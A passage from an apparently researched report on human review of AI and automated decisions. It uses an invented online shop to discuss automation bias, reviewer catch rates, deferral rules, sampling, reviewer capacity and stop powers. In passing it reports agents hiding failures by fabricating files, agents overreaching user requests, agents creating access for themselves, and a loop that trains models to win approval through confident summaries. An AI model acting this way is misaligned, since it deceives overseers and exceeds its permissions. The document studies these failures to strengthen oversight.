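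- An error reaches a program that the map did not connect to it.
- A fixed period, such as six months, has passed since the last sort.

The last trigger catches what the others miss, but only if something happens when nobody responds. For example, the shop could have the photo tagger's connections to other programs expire after six months unless an employee renews them.

Programs can also move towards less oversight. Dayos says it will reconsider some of the actions its agent may not touch as safeguards improve. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, suggest widening what an agent may do only where there is evidence that its operators can detect failures and recover from them safely. Their rule of thumb requires more than a low error rate. The shop would learn little from a year without a wrong freeze about how quickly it could find and compensate the sellers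 if the program froze 500 accounts overnight. It would learn more from a rehearsal on test accounts.

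## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

When the online shop calculated whether review was worth the cost, it assumed that a reviewer catches 60% of wrong decisions. The answer depends heavily on that figure. Even when each error caused 0.9 further errors, the shop would lose money on review if the reviewer caught fewer than 20% of the wrong decisions. Psychologists were measuring how well people catch machines' mistakes long before AI agents existed. People often do poorly in these studies, but some do well, and the studies give some idea of why.

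### Why people miss errors

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task. Some had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and some did not. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better on the monitoring task. Those who had it made *omission errors*, missing events when it failed to alert them. They also made *commission errors*, following its advice even though other instruments, which were always right, contradicted it.

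Both could happen in the shop. An analyst who waits for alarms may miss a wrong price that triggers none, and a reviewer may approve an account freeze even though the seller's records explain the suspicious payments.

Automation bias is hard to train away. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites studies in which it persisted after training and after explicit instructions to check the system. It affects experts too. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were.

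The timing of the recommendation also matters. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked participants to judge defendants in simulated criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice harmed participants' judgments more when they saw it before making their own judgment than after. Reviewers who see the program's recommendation as soon as they open a case are in the worse position.

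Errors are also harder to find when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 by asking people to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, apparently because they gave up each search sooner. A program that is right 99% of the time puts its reviewer in a similar position. Checking a benefits claim is not much like scanning a picture, so the exact figures may not apply to that work. But in studies of people monitoring automated equipment, they also generally detected more failures when the equipment was less reliable.

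In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. Designers automate the routine part of a job and leave the operator whatever the machine can't handle. The operator's remaining work is therefore harder than her old job, and she gets less practice at it. Suppose an employee of the shop used to set prices by hand and has spent two years watching a program do it. She will have to take over when the program fails, probably on a day when the market is behaving unusually. Bainbridge also pointed out that even a highly motivated person can't stay properly attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens.

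She also argues that an organisation installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the person overseeing it can't check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. The overseer can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if human judgment wasn't good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve them.

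This argument is convincing for high-speed trading but weaker where checking a decision is easier than making one. For example, a dispatcher who could not have found the shortest route for forty deliveries can still see that the program has sent a van to the wrong city.

### What happens when a person joins the program

*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) tested the effect of letting people change an algorithm's output. The 292 participants, most of them students in Zurich, each predicted how 20 American high school pupils had ranked in a national maths test, using short profiles with facts such as family background and favourite subject. They could choose to get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and they knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers randomly assigned 108 participants to submit the estimate unchanged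 and 184 to a group that could adjust it.

Being able to adjust the algorithm's estimates made people more willing to use it. Those who couldn't adjust them chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and those who could chose it 7 percentage points more often. But the average error rose slightly, by about 3%, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. It should worry an organisation more that people were less likely to adjust the worst estimates. They adjusted only 60% of the worst quarter, which were at least 26 percentiles off, compared with 64% of the rest. When they did adjust one of the worst estimates, they moved it by less than they moved the others.

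The participants changed 63% of all estimates, so they were not simply approving them. But they probably could not tell which estimates were bad, because they saw the same nine facts as the model and got no feedback on their accuracy. They could not have known, for example, that a pupil with an ordinary profile had done brilliantly in the test. The experiment is therefore a good guide to reviewers who see only what the program saw, but not to those who can get more information, such as by calling the school.

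*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. It expresses each difference in performance as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points.

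On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). If accuracy was all that mattered, an organisation would, on average, have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

The average hides a large difference. Where people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI alone beat people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's, by 0.54. One set of researchers got both results with the same set-up and equally accurate programs:

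| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the birds, the program got 27% wrong and only 10% remained wrong, so people corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors (63%). With the hotel reviews, errors rose from 27% to 31%, so people must have overturned more than 5% of the program's right answers, even if they corrected none of its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the program.

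The cost test for review may explain part of the pattern. With an error rate of p, a catch rate of c and a share f of right decisions wrongly overturned, a reviewer reduces the total number of wrong decisions only if

c·p > f·(1 − p).

The table shows how few correct decisions a reviewer who catches 60% of errors can overturn before she does more harm than good.

| Program's error rate | Right decisions for each wrong one | Highest f at which she still helps |
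|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 15% |
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.06% |

As the program improves, the reviewer has to become much more careful about overturning it, and Wolfe's result suggests that she will also catch a smaller share of its errors. The table counts every mistake equally, so it doesn't apply where one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. For example, a bank may accept many needless checks to stop one large fraud.

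The programs in these experiments are now old, and results varied greatly between experiments. Most of the experiments asked people to choose between fixed options. In the smaller number that asked them to write or create something, people and programs together did slightly better than either alone, though the gain could be due to chance. But if the pattern still holds, it will matter more as programs improve, because adding a person will lower accuracy on more tasks.

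Having the program explain its recommendations may not help. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, and Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in recommendations that were wrong.

### Reviewers who overrode a faulty score

The best evidence on the other side comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. A program gives them a risk score for each report. For a time, it miscalculated some inputs about families' history with child welfare services, so some of the scores it showed were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen.

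The call workers were very good at identifying families whose score was too low, and were more likely to send those reports for investigation. Before the county introduced the program, 18% of investigations led to a new case and another 19% concerned a family with a case already open. Afterwards the figures were 21% and 23%, raising the total from 37% to 44%, so a smaller share of investigations led to nothing.

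This was a before-and-after comparison, so other things may have changed in the meantime. The corrected score is also only a prediction, so a worker whose decision was closer to it than to the wrong score wasn't necessarily right about the family. In *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks described staff in the same county who felt tempted to adjust their own estimates to match the program's. Both accounts may be accurate, since a worker can feel that temptation in most cases and still reject a score that conflicts with the case file.

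In each of the good cases, the reviewer had evidence that did not come from the program. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* attributes the county workers' good result to their freedom to depart from the score and their access to the correct information in the county's records. The students in Zurich had the same freedom but no other source of information. The people who classified birds had knowledge of their own, and the maintainer who rejected malicious code in July 2026 could examine the change itself.

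Independent evidence helps a reviewer find the program's errors but doesn't prevent the reviewer's own. The London officers could compare the two faces themselves. American judges know far more about a defendant than a risk score contains, and they have full authority to ignore it. According to Green, they often use that authority to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing, and they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Some of these overrides may reflect concerns that the tool leaves out, but a racial difference at the same score is hard to defend that way.

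### People who supervise AI agents

Organisations already depend heavily on people to check agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 systems in use. Of these, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how well ordinary users catch an agent's errors. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, each supervised an agent through 18 actions in a simulated day of tasks such as e-mail, travel and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action themselves, and a language model reviewed the actions for another group. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: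 spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

People who reviewed every action approved 96 of the 238 that overreached, so they caught 60%, which happens to be the rate the shop assumed. The language model stopped about 54%. The group with rules stopped only about 40%, although people might be expected to think more clearly about a rule in advance than about the eleventh prompt of the day.

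This was because they picked "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which sent most of the decisions back to them later. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group, people had approved 133 when the agent asked. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save participants time once Yan counted the minutes spent setting them.

The 60% could be too high or too low for real use. Seven actions in 18 is a very high rate of overreach, and if rare errors are harder to spot, people would catch a smaller share of the errors from an agent that overreaches once a month. But people whose own money is at stake may read the prompts more carefully than study participants do.

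Programmers also miss many errors, even though they should be better at catching them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a check fail visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the checks. People readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident.

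Participants had usually done some checking, but their checks were generic and could not have exposed the problem. Suppose an agent writes code that applies discounts, and it fails only when a customer uses two vouchers. Repeatedly testing it on an order with one voucher will not reveal the defect. A useful check gives a different result if the defect is present. Some participants did produce evidence of the defect but misread it.

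The researchers also interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they had checked the system's work at first and stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. This is a sensible use of time for unimportant tasks. But several people did not notice they had stopped checking until something went visibly wrong, such as when the AI cited an article that did not exist.

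Giving people a better view of an agent's work doesn't necessarily make their reviews more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People who read a list of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed a screen that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

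Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in Zurich too, where people who could adjust the estimates trusted their predictions more but made slightly worse ones. An organisation that asks its reviewers whether they feel in control will therefore learn little about how many errors they catch.

An agent's accuracy is not a good guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To bring both to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's, a difference of 960 reviews over 10,000 tasks. One likely reason is that the second system's mistakes were easier to single out, so people could skip more of its good work.

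There is less evidence about whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites reports from software developers who find it hard to stay engaged, research on skill loss with other automated tools, and an early study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less brain connectivity. Writing an essay is a different task from reviewing an agent's work. One interviewee in Dissanayake and colleagues' study reported getting rusty at coding. Bainbridge's argument makes the decline plausible, but researchers would have to follow the same overseers for months and test them on known errors to measure it.

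### Should institutions have to justify a system first?

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, so an agency can get around these restrictions by having someone click a button. Others require that officials keep their discretion or that oversight be "meaningful", which usually means that people can override the program, understand it and consider other information. Green argues from results like those above that people generally override programs badly, that explanations don't help them much, and that they rely on the program even when told not to.

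If he is right, requiring a human reviewer makes matters worse. It reassures the public that a flawed program is safe, and it shifts the blame for any harm from the managers who bought the program to a junior official who had little power over it.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consult a program called COMPAS that predicts reoffending. The court relied on judges' discretion to make up for the program's faults and required a written list of warnings. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use it if it isn't allowed to change them.

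He proposes that an agency first have to justify in writing why it wants to use an algorithm at all. It would have to show evidence that the algorithm improves decisions and that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval.

Even when a person reviewed the fraud findings of Michigan's unemployment agency, 44% were wrong. A rule requiring evidence that reviewers catch errors would have made the agency test them on cases with known answers. The agency would probably then have discovered the problem before it took anyone's wages.

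Allegheny County is a harder case for Green. He acknowledges that its staff overrode many errors, but cites other research in which wrong algorithmic advice made experts' judgments worse. His proposal would let a county rely on its staff to catch errors if it could prove that they do. But Allegheny's proof came from an accident after the program was in use. To prove it beforehand, the county would have needed a trial with deliberately wrong scores.

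The proposal also puts the burden of proof only on the new system. Unaided officials make mistakes too, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved on people alone by a good margin. A slow approval process could leave a bad human system in place for years. An agency could address this by reporting the error rate of its current staff alongside the program's.

Green's evidence is mainly about whether people correct errors, so it doesn't weaken the other reasons for involving a person. But an agency shouldn't count a person involved for those other reasons as a safeguard against mistakes.

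### When a reliable tool is unfit for high-stakes use

Some specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have reluctantly come to think that the greatest danger comes from a program reliable enough for people to trust but that still makes serious mistakes. In high-stakes decisions, they would not let such a program replace a person until it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient human expert.

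An invented example shows why a better program can lead to worse results:

| Program's error rate | Share the reviewer catches | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80%, because she has learned to distrust it | 2% |
| 4% | 25%, because it is nearly always right | 3% |
| 0.1% | 0%, because she has stopped looking | 0.1% |

The reviewer in the last row is completely complacent, but this does little harm. Nobody supervises a car's automatic gearbox, for example, and few drivers are hurt as a result. The dangerous case is the middle row. A real example is a car that steers itself while the driver has to keep watching the road.

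This view allows two ways of using programs that are not good enough to run alone. The first is to give people a tool with flaws obvious enough to keep them alert, but which offers something they lack, such as patterns from a very large set of records. But the tool may improve until people trust it too much, and nobody may notice when that happens. The second is to split the task between the program and people, so that neither has to check the other's work. At an airport, for example, automatic gates can check passports while officers deal with customs.

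Crootof and colleagues warn that splitting tasks between people and machines creates problems that neither has alone. This happened at Überlingen, where one crew followed the controller and the other followed the automatic warning system. Lawmakers notice that algorithms handle unusual cases badly, add a person who handles them well, and expect the combination to have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this the MABA-MABA trap, after the old practice of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". They want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of people and machines, including the handoffs between them.

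The airport gates avoid this problem only if the officers don't have to watch them. Research on complacency suggests that people monitor a reliable machine less well when they also have manual tasks to do, so a badly divided job can be worse than an undivided one. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The average gain was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain.

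The main objection is that this position may be too strict. In the experiments where the AI was better than people, people who used it still did better than people alone, by 0.74 on average. Refusing to use any program in the middle row could mean keeping a human process that gets 8% of decisions wrong. A defender could reply that people have little time to become complacent in a single session, like the 20 predictions in Zurich, and that an average over many small decisions is a weak reason to rely on a program when one mistake can bring down an aircraft.

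The "better than a human" standard may also be too lenient for programs that affect one another. Copies of a program that makes fewer errors than a human expert can still do more damage than a thousand experts if the copies' errors are correlated. The standard would have to require a smaller total loss when many decisions go wrong at once, which an error rate for single decisions doesn't measure.

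### Whether design can keep overseers alert

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi agree with much of this criticism. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" because an agent produces more material than anyone can read, asks for approval again and again, and takes over the work that would have maintained the person's skills. But they think these problems come from how companies build agents today, which companies could change.

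Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make the problem worse, though they don't show that it has happened. A tired user approves a plan without reading it closely. The developer counts the approval as a success and uses it to train the next version. That version gets better at winning approval, for example by writing confident summaries that are easy to skim, so the next user has even less reason to read closely. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers treat approval as a measure of good work.

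Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that users will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works. The second is that clearer logs and explanations will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but point out that reading them takes attention that overseers have already used up. The third is that better-trained models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that developers train models partly on human approval, so if overseers approve carelessly, the models will learn from those approvals.

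Recent experiments support part of their case. The programmers in Dissanayake's study caught the visible failures, so software that makes hidden defects visible should help. But sensible design changes can also fail. The screen that listed an agent's assumptions made people faster and more confident but no more accurate. Yan's rules spared people about seven prompts a day, which should have reduced fatigue, but more of the overreaching actions got through.

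Whether a design keeps people alert has to be tested by counting the errors they catch. Another obstacle, Mitchell and colleagues note, is that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. A company that chooses the design its customers prefer may well pick the one that lets more errors through. Mitchell and colleagues recommend measures that are part of the review's design, such as planting known errors and rotating staff.

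### Failures spread over many decisions

Nearly all of these experiments test separate decisions. In Zurich, a participant's decision about one pupil didn't affect the next, and misclassifying one bird doesn't cause anyone to misclassify another. The 18 actions in Yan's study were from the same day, but participants judged each by itself. A high catch rate in such a test doesn't show that the same people would notice a failure spread over several programs.

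They might well do worse when each program works as designed, because a reviewer who checks only one of them will find nothing wrong, just as the programmers' silent defects passed every check. For this kind of failure, the information reviewers see may matter more than how carefully they check it. The person who approved the coat's price cuts one at a time would have scored perfectly on any test of whether each cut followed the rules, but a colleague with a chart of the whole day's prices would have spotted the problem immediately.

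Adding reviewers may help less than it seems to. If five people each watch one program and each has a 60% chance of noticing something odd, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%, provided they notice or miss things independently. But noticing something odd is only the first step, as OpenAI's early sightings of its agents' messages showed. To measure whether a group of reviewers can catch such a failure, researchers could plant one fault that affects several programs, show each reviewer only one program, and time how long the group takes to stop the right program.

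## Setting up a review that works

The online shop needs people to review the account freezes and large stock orders that its programs propose, and it may want people to check some other decisions too. How many errors these reviewers catch depends a good deal on choices the shop makes before anyone opens a case, beginning with which cases it sends them.

### Which cases go to a person

Reviewing a whole stream of decisions can cost more than it saves, but the shop can apply a similar cost test to each case separately. This is *Chow's rule*. Let p be the estimated chance that the program's decision is wrong, L the loss if it is, and r the cost of a review. The shop should refer the case to a person when

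p > r / L.

If the program decides alone, the expected loss is p × L, where p is the chance of an error and L is the loss it would cause. A review is worth doing when it costs less than this. If a review costs $2 and an error would cost $100, that means reviewing any decision with more than a 2% chance of error. The idea comes from work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rule for rejecting doubtful characters.

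Suppose 100 of the shop's 10,000 decisions are wrong, but the risk is uneven. Each of 9,000 decisions has a 0.2% chance of being wrong, and each of the other 1,000 has an 8.2% chance. As before, a wrong decision costs $100, and the reviewer catches 60% of errors and never overturns a right decision.

| Cases reviewed | Review cost | Loss prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | $20,000 | $6,000 | −$14,000 |
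| Only the 1,000 above the threshold | $2,000 | $4,920 | +$2,920 |

This form of Chow's rule assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If she catches 60%, the threshold rises to $2 / (0.6 × $100), or about 3.3%, which selects the same 1,000 cases in this example.

The rule doesn't need an accurate estimate for every case, as long as the estimate falls on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question where an error is five times as bad as a referral. The program then decides alone if one answer is more than 80% likely, whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that nobody has the exact probabilities in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed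 that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimates contain errors. The 2000 paper proposes a separate threshold for each kind of answer. If the shop's fraud program underestimates its errors mainly when it clears an account, for example, the shop can send more of those cases to a person without changing the rule for freezes.

Chow's rule also ignores how good the reviewer is at a particular case. If a program is unsure because a delivery receipt is illegible, the person may be just as unsure. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) suggests that it can be better to refer cases where the program is more certain but the person is more accurate still. Suppose the program and the reviewer each have a 55% chance of reading the receipt correctly. For some odd payments, the program has a 90% chance of being right, but the reviewer has a 99% chance because she can phone the seller.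 If she has time for only one case, Chow's rule sends her the receipt, although she is no more likely than the program to read it correctly. At $100 per mistake, having her check the payments instead would have reduced the expected loss by 0.09 × $100 = $9.

*Learning to defer* takes this into account. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) describes a program that either makes a prediction or passes the case to a person. Developers train it to improve the combined result of program and person rather than its own accuracy. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes training two functions, one to make predictions and one to choose whether the program or the person decides. According to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026), if mistakes by either are equally harmful and review takes no time or money, the best rule is to refer a case when the person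 is more likely than the program to be right. If the program's probabilities are perfectly accurate, a person can do better only if she has information that the program lacks, as the reviewer with the phone does.

These rules are optimal only under their assumptions. Learning to defer also requires a record of how well reviewers do on different kinds of cases, and a shop with a few reviewers won't have enough data to model each one. It could still compare how often they catch errors in different types of cases, such as illegible receipts and odd payments, and stop sending them any type on which they do no better than the program.

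### Why the shop also needs a random sample

A confidence score can be badly wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose a fault makes the stock count show 4 coats instead of 40. The pricing program raises the price and gives this decision a 99% chance of being right. The decision would be right if the shop had 4 coats, but the score measures how well the price fits the data, not whether the data are correct. The ordering program reads the same count and orders more coats with an equally high score. Sending reviewers the cases on which two models disagree won't catch the errors that both make.

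Scores also become unreliable when conditions change, because developers set them using past cases. A new kind of fraud that looks like ordinary trade may get the same low risk score. The EDPS gives the example of Babylon Health's symptom checker. In a 2018 report, Britain's healthcare regulator described cases in which the checker missed serious conditions such as heart attacks. If the program finds nothing serious, a rule based on its own estimate won't send the patient to a doctor.

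The shop can find these errors only if people also check a random sample of the cases that look safe. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that learn from human feedback as they run but get it only on the cases they refer to a person. Without the random sample, the shop would likewise learn only about difficult cases.

Suppose the error rate among the 9,000 supposedly safe decisions rises from 0.2% to 3%. If people check a random 100 of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is

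1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

At the old error rate it was about 18%. Checking the sample won't catch most errors, but if reviewers found two or three in a day, the shop would know its scores no longer work.

Sampling usually happens after decisions take effect, and people outside the sample get no remedy. The EDPS therefore recommends including different groups of people in the sample and checking risky or uncertain cases more often. If sellers in one region account for 2% of cases, a random sample of 100 will include about two of them, so the shop needs a separate sample of those sellers to find out whether the program treats them worse.

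AI agents may need a person's review for reasons other than the score of a single action. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes software that always pauses for certain actions and lets an agent ask for help when it is unsure. The program that coordinates the agents can also start a review if it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs across the whole group. That check would suit the case of the coat whose price dropped by just under 2% an hour, because no individual cut looked risky. The paper is a design proposal, though, and gives no evidence that such triggers catch the right cases.

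### What the reviewer sees and what she can answer

Once a case reaches a reviewer, the organization has to decide what to ask. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) compare the possible arrangements using an idea from the theory of computation, in which a program pauses to question an outside source, here a person. They call a question real only if different answers can lead to different results, and being able to stop the program doesn't count. Their example is a program that plans a driver's route.

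| Arrangement | What the person can do | With the route planner | Likely failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | Let the result through or stop it | Accept or reject one route | Tiredness, automation bias, fear of stopping the process |
| Endpoint action | Answer one real question, which settles the result | Choose one of several routes | Incomplete or confusing information at the only decision point |
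| Involved interaction | Answer several real questions while the program works | Settle the destination, time and stops in turn | Unclear roles, tiredness, many answers that barely change the result |

A person can answer twenty yes-or-no questions. In theory, a planner could replace them with one list of all the possible outcomes, but the list would have 2²⁰ entries (more than a million), which is too many for a person to read.

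Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because each question reveals something about what the program is doing. But after twenty answers and twenty calculations, it is hard to tell which one caused a bad result. With a single final approval, it is easier to identify who decided, but that person learns much less about how the program reached its result. Their argument is theoretical, and they didn't test whether reviewers catch more errors in one arrangement than the other. Extra questions also take time, and people who answer too many may stop thinking about them.

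For account freezes, a good compromise might be to ask the reviewer a few questions whose answers affect the decision. The shop could replace "Freeze this account?" with "Did the seller tell us about the new bank account?" To answer, the reviewer has to read the seller's messages, and a "yes" cancels the freeze. The shop can check that the answer matters by running the same case with both answers. If the result is the same, the question only wastes the reviewer's time.

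Reviewers also need information early enough to act on it. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but didn't warn the driver until 0.2 seconds before. The driver shares the blame because she had been looking down, but even an attentive driver could not have used a warning that late.

The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the program. Reviewers who did well in earlier studies had such evidence. For an account freeze, her screen should show the seller's payments and messages, not just the program's summary of them. This matters more with agents, because they may give misleading accounts of their work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which agents hid failures, for example by making up files, and proposes checking their summaries against the raw logs.

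Ideally the reviewer forms her own view before she sees the recommendation. In Agudo and colleagues' experiment, wrong advice did less harm when people had already made a judgment. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced the radiologists' accuracy, whatever their level of experience. The study didn't test whether hiding the suggestions at first would have helped.

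Writing down a first judgment takes time, so the EDPS suggests it for tasks that aren't urgent. The written judgments also let the shop measure automation bias. If a reviewer initially disagrees with the program in 30 cases and then adopts its answer in 28 of them, she may be deferring to it too readily. The shop can check this by asking a colleague to review those 28 cases without seeing the program's recommendation.

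The EDPS applies the same principle when two people review an important decision. If each independently catches 60% of errors, together they catch 1 − 0.4² = 84%. If the second reviewer can see that the first has approved the case, the two will probably miss more of the same errors, which makes the gain smaller. Some errors are hard for anyone to find, so 84% is optimistic even when the reviewers work separately.

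When programs affect one another, the reviewer needs to see how information moves between them. An order for more coats looks reasonable when a shop has 4 left, but if the reviewer's screen shows that the count fell from 40 to 4 in one minute without any sales, she can tell that the order is based on a faulty count. Reid and colleagues recommend a diagram of these flows and a readable record of each handover, with the task, the sender and the recipient. They also suggest testing reviewers by giving them finished pieces of work, asking them to reconstruct what happened, and counting the handovers they miss. They report no measured effects, but the shop could run this test before paying for a new screen.

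### How many reviewers

Reviewers can do their job properly only if the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs is no more than the time they have. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) uses this condition to explain when review becomes a formality.

Suppose the shop has grown and refers 400 cases a day, each of which needs six minutes of review. That is 40 hours of work a day. After breaks, meetings and training, a reviewer has about five productive hours a day. If the shop plans to fill only 80% of them, each reviewer contributes four hours, so it needs 40 / 4 = 10 reviewers.

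The spare 20% is for busy days. Ten people have 50 productive hours, enough for 500 cases, so on a normal day of 400 they can also clear a backlog of 100. Eight people would have only the 40 hours that 400 cases require, so one day with 500 cases would leave them with a backlog of 100 and no spare time to clear it. The five productive hours per person and the 80% are assumptions, which the shop should replace with figures from its own records.

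The six minutes also have to be enough for a proper review. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of students' tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they concentrated on borderline grades or looked for mistakes the system was likely to make. The workshops recorded how people felt about the work, so they don't show which approach finds more errors.

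If the volume doubles to 800 cases a day, the work takes 80 hours, and the ten reviewers have at most 50. If they still spend six minutes on each case, 300 cases a day are left over. After five days, 1,500 are waiting, which would take the whole team three days to clear even if nothing new came in. If the reviewers try to finish all 800 each day, they have 3 minutes and 45 seconds per case. The team would need 20 people to return to the original load per person.

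This is *oversight saturation*, in which decisions arrive faster than people can properly examine them. Reid and colleagues warn that it can exist long before a failure reveals it. The problem is harder to notice when reviewers rush than when they let a backlog build, because the queue stays short and the team appears to have doubled its output. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that the overload tends to last where anyone can submit work, because the volume can grow faster than an organisation can hire and train reviewers.

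Referring too many cases to a reviewer can let more errors through. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated the review of 125 actions by coding agents, many of them hard to judge. The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable for the first 50 cases. With each further case, the chance of catching a dangerous action fell by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. When the system referred every action, 39% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 22% when it referred 72% of the actions.

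The pattern follows from the fatigue that Turan assumed, which nobody measured in real reviewers. Real people also make mistakes when they are fresh. The simulation is a good reason not to treat "refer everything" as the safe option, but the shop can't use it to work out how many cases its own staff can handle.

When reviewers reach capacity, the shop should slow the programs down rather than cut into the reviewers' six minutes. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer in advance. When cases exceed it, the system has to add a delay, pause less important agents or bring in more people. They don't report how well such limits work in practice, but the only alternatives are to review fewer cases or to review them less carefully.

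A large stock order can usually wait until tomorrow, but an account freeze is harder to delay because the fraud program can hold a seller's payments for only two hours by itself. If the wait for review is longer than that, the shop has to extend the hold, which may hurt an innocent seller, or release the money, which may go to a thief. The shop should decide in advance which it will do.

The shop could also raise Chow's threshold when reviewers are busy, since each referral then delays other cases. This makes sense when errors are easy to fix. But a sudden increase in referrals may mean that something has broken, such as a wrong stock count that triggers hundreds of large orders. If the threshold rises automatically, the shop will approve more of these orders without review when it most needs to check them. It would be safer to alert a manager, who can find the cause before changing the threshold.

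### Power to stop, undo and revoke

A reviewer who rejects a bad stock order achieves little if the program proposes it again an hour later. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers be able to stop an agent, pause the whole process, reverse actions that aren't yet final, withdraw access to tools and switch to manual work.

Stopping one agent may not stop the others it has started. Reid and colleagues therefore want a shutdown to pass down to every agent the first one launched, and time limits to end any that the shutdown misses. Each agent also needs its own login. If the pricing and ordering programs share one, a reviewer can't cut off pricing without stopping orders too, so she may hesitate. She also has to revoke any access the agents have created for themselves, or later agents may use it, as happened at OpenAI.

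A decision is easiest to undo if the shop leaves time before acting on it. For example, the ordering program could collect orders during the day and send them to suppliers at 5 p.m. A reviewer who finds a faulty stock count at 3 p.m. can then cancel every order based on it, including those other reviewers have approved.

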